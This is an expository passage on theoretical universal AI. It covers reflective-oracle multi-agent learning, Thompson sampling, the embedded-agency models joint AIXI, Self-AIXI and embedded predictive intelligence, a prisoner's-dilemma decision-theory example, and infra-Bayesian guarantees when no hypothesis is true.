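Dean Foster and Peyton Young add a small random real number to every payoff. With probability 1, no two actions then have exactly the same value, so rational players in matching pennies never randomize. If they learned to predict each other, one would exploit the other's predictable choices. Wyeth and colleagues point out that their class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real payoffs. Their theorem is therefore compatible with Foster and Young's, but it doesn't cover payoffs drawn from a continuous range.

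When the game is unknown, Bayes-optimal players can fail even with a grain of truth. In an example from the 2016 paper, the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third, although either could win every round by changing policy. Dogmatic priors keep both players from changing, and both correctly predict their own winnings.

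Thompson sampling avoids this. If all players use it over the reflective class, then for any ε above zero, the probability that a given player is within ε of a best reply converges to 1 in every computable game. The players need not know at the start that the others exist. With a suitable oracle, their policies are limit computable. Wyeth and colleagues add that the prior weights must sum to exactly 1, since otherwise the agent's random draw might not select any environment.

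Leike notes that two Thompson samplers won't necessarily learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because always defecting is also an equilibrium. The players also generally don't learn what would happen after histories they never reach, so their replies to unexpected moves may be poor.

All these results assume that every agent consults the same oracle. Reflective oracles can differ in how they fill in missing probability and break ties. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for humans, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

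### An agent that is part of its world

With a reflective oracle, an agent can treat other agents as part of its environment, but the agent itself is still outside that environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating them. Nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. But a real machine runs on hardware that obeys the same laws as everything around it, so events in the world can change the computation that chooses its actions.

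The most direct remedy is to apply Solomonoff's M to the whole history, including actions, and to judge each action by conditioning M on that action. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. Its hypotheses gain weight by predicting both the agent's own actions and the percepts, whereas AIXI's hypotheses take the actions as inputs and predict only the percepts. Researchers usually assumed that such an agent would fail, but nobody had proved it.

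Wyeth and Hutter prove that the joint mixture can fail to predict a very simple environment, where each percept copies the latest action. For some infinite sequence of actions, the mixture's probability for the correct percept does not converge to 1, and the product of these probabilities goes to 0. AIXI's mixture ξ keeps this product at or above the prior weight of the copying environment, so the joint mixture does not dominate ξ.

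Missing probability contributes to this failure. If we rescale the joint mixture so that the probabilities of the next symbol always add up to 1, it learns to predict any deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments, but the question is open.

The failure occurs when a predictor faces the worst possible sequence of actions. Such a sequence must be incomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce one. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because joint AIXI's own actions come from a process outside its hypothesis class, which makes useful guarantees about them hard to find. They leave open whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. Their theorems don't cover agents whose hardware the environment damages or changes.

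Wyeth and Hutter also discuss a more radical model that Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed in 2012, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter aren't convinced that a model with so few assumptions makes a useful theory of intelligence.

### Predicting one's own actions

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own behaviour but keeps the agent and the environment separate. It has one mixture ξ over environments and another mixture ζ over policies. It takes the action that would have the highest value in ξ if ζ chose every later action. This single comparison, based on a forecast, replaces AIXI's long alternation of maxima and averages.

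The choice then depends on what the agent expects of itself. In the earlier box that needs warming up, left always gives 0.5, while right gives nothing on its first press and 1 on every later press. Suppose Self-AIXI knows this but has always pressed left. It expects to go on doing so, for a value of 0.5. It has no record of its own behaviour with a warm box, so the prior behind ζ decides what it expects to do there. If ζ gives right a probability s at each later step, pressing right now is worth

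0.9 × (s + 0.5(1 − s))

at γ = 0.9, which is more than 0.5 only if s is above 1/9. With s = 0.05, pressing right is worth 0.4725, so the agent presses left, although always pressing right would be worth 0.9.

Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's. They assume that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class that ζ covers, and that it meets a technical condition called "reasonable off-policy". Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct classes that satisfy the first assumption. According to their 2025 paper, nobody has shown that any pair of classes satisfies the second. Even a complete proof would show only that Self-AIXI becomes as good as AIXI.

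*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops the separation between agent and environment. Each of its hypotheses describes how a whole universe evolves, including the agent and how it learns. The prior favours short programs, and a program for two similar agents can be shorter than one for two unrelated agents because it only has to describe what they share once. The agent therefore tends to expect similar agents to act alike, and treats its own choice as evidence about theirs.

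This can change what the agent does in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 0.6, mutual defection pays each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0. An agent that gives probability s to its partner making the same choice expects 0.6s from cooperating and 0.2s + (1 − s) from defecting, so it cooperates if s is above 5/7. This agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that one would most like to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory considers only what an action brings about, and recommends defection even against an exact copy.

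The paper shows that these agents' play converges to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs. This requires each agent's class to contain the true universe, including the agent itself. The paper again uses reflective oracles to meet this condition. Even in equilibrium, an agent's beliefs about the effects of actions nobody takes may be wrong. For instance, an agent that always cooperates may never test its belief about how its partner would respond to defection.

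### What remains when no hypothesis is true

Suppose the true environment is not in the class. The mixture's total log loss still exceeds that of any environment ν in the class by at most ln(1/w(ν)), since this bound needs no true source. To compare the mixture with μ, we add the expected excess loss of a forecaster who uses ν when μ is true, written Dₙ(μ, ν):

expected excess loss over n steps ≤ ln(1/w(ν)) + Dₙ(μ, ν).

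This bound can be very good. Suppose a lamp flashes green with a fixed, incomputable probability close to one half. The class contains a coin whose probability is within 2^(−10) of the true one. Over a million flashes, using that coin instead of the true probability loses at most about 2 nats. Specifying the coin's ten binary digits adds about 7 nats, on top of a constant for the rest of the program. Over longer runs, it is worth specifying more digits, so the average excess per flash goes to zero, even though the bound on the total keeps growing. An incomputable constant of nature would therefore do little harm to prediction.

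On-policy convergence also holds when μ is outside the class, provided some environment in the class agrees with μ on every history the agent produces. For example, an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows AIXI's policy, and reward 1 forever after any deviation, is not in AIXI's class because AIXI is incomputable. But while AIXI acts there, it receives the same percepts as in an environment that always gives 0, which is in the class. AIXI therefore learns to predict its own rewards correctly, yet it keeps getting 0 when any other action would have secured a reward of 1. If no environment in the class comes close to μ on the agent's own histories, even the agent's estimate of its own value may stay wrong forever.

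Incomplete hypotheses make the assumption easier to satisfy. In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis can be a set H of environments with no probabilities assigned within the set. Such a set can represent ignorance, much as missing probability can. In a simple version, the agent rates a policy under H by its lowest value across the environments in H. It then averages these ratings over the hypotheses, weighted by their priors, and chooses the policy with the highest average.

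For example, suppose the left button gives 0.5, while the right button gives 1 at even steps and follows an uncomputable rule at odd steps. No computable environment describes this box completely. But the hypothesis "right gives 1 at even steps" is still true of it, because it leaves the odd steps open. A policy that presses left at odd steps and right at even steps earns an average of 0.75 in every environment that fits this hypothesis.

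The averaging argument behind the self-optimizing theorem carries over to such sets. Let v\*(H) be the highest worst-case value that any policy achieves under H, and let Δ be the weighted average amount by which some rival policy falls short of v\* across all hypotheses. If the true environment μ belongs to H, the value of the agent's policy π satisfies

V(π, μ) ≥ v\*(H) − Δ/w(H).

The true environment now only has to belong to one of the sets, but the guarantee is weak if that set is too broad. The set of all environments contains the true one, but its best worst-case value is 0 because it also contains the environment that always gives 0. In the box above, the hypothesis guarantees an average of only 0.75, even if choosing right actually gives 1 at every step. Traps also remain a problem. Δ is small only if a single policy does well under every hypothesis, and an irreversible choice between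 two buttons can make that impossible.
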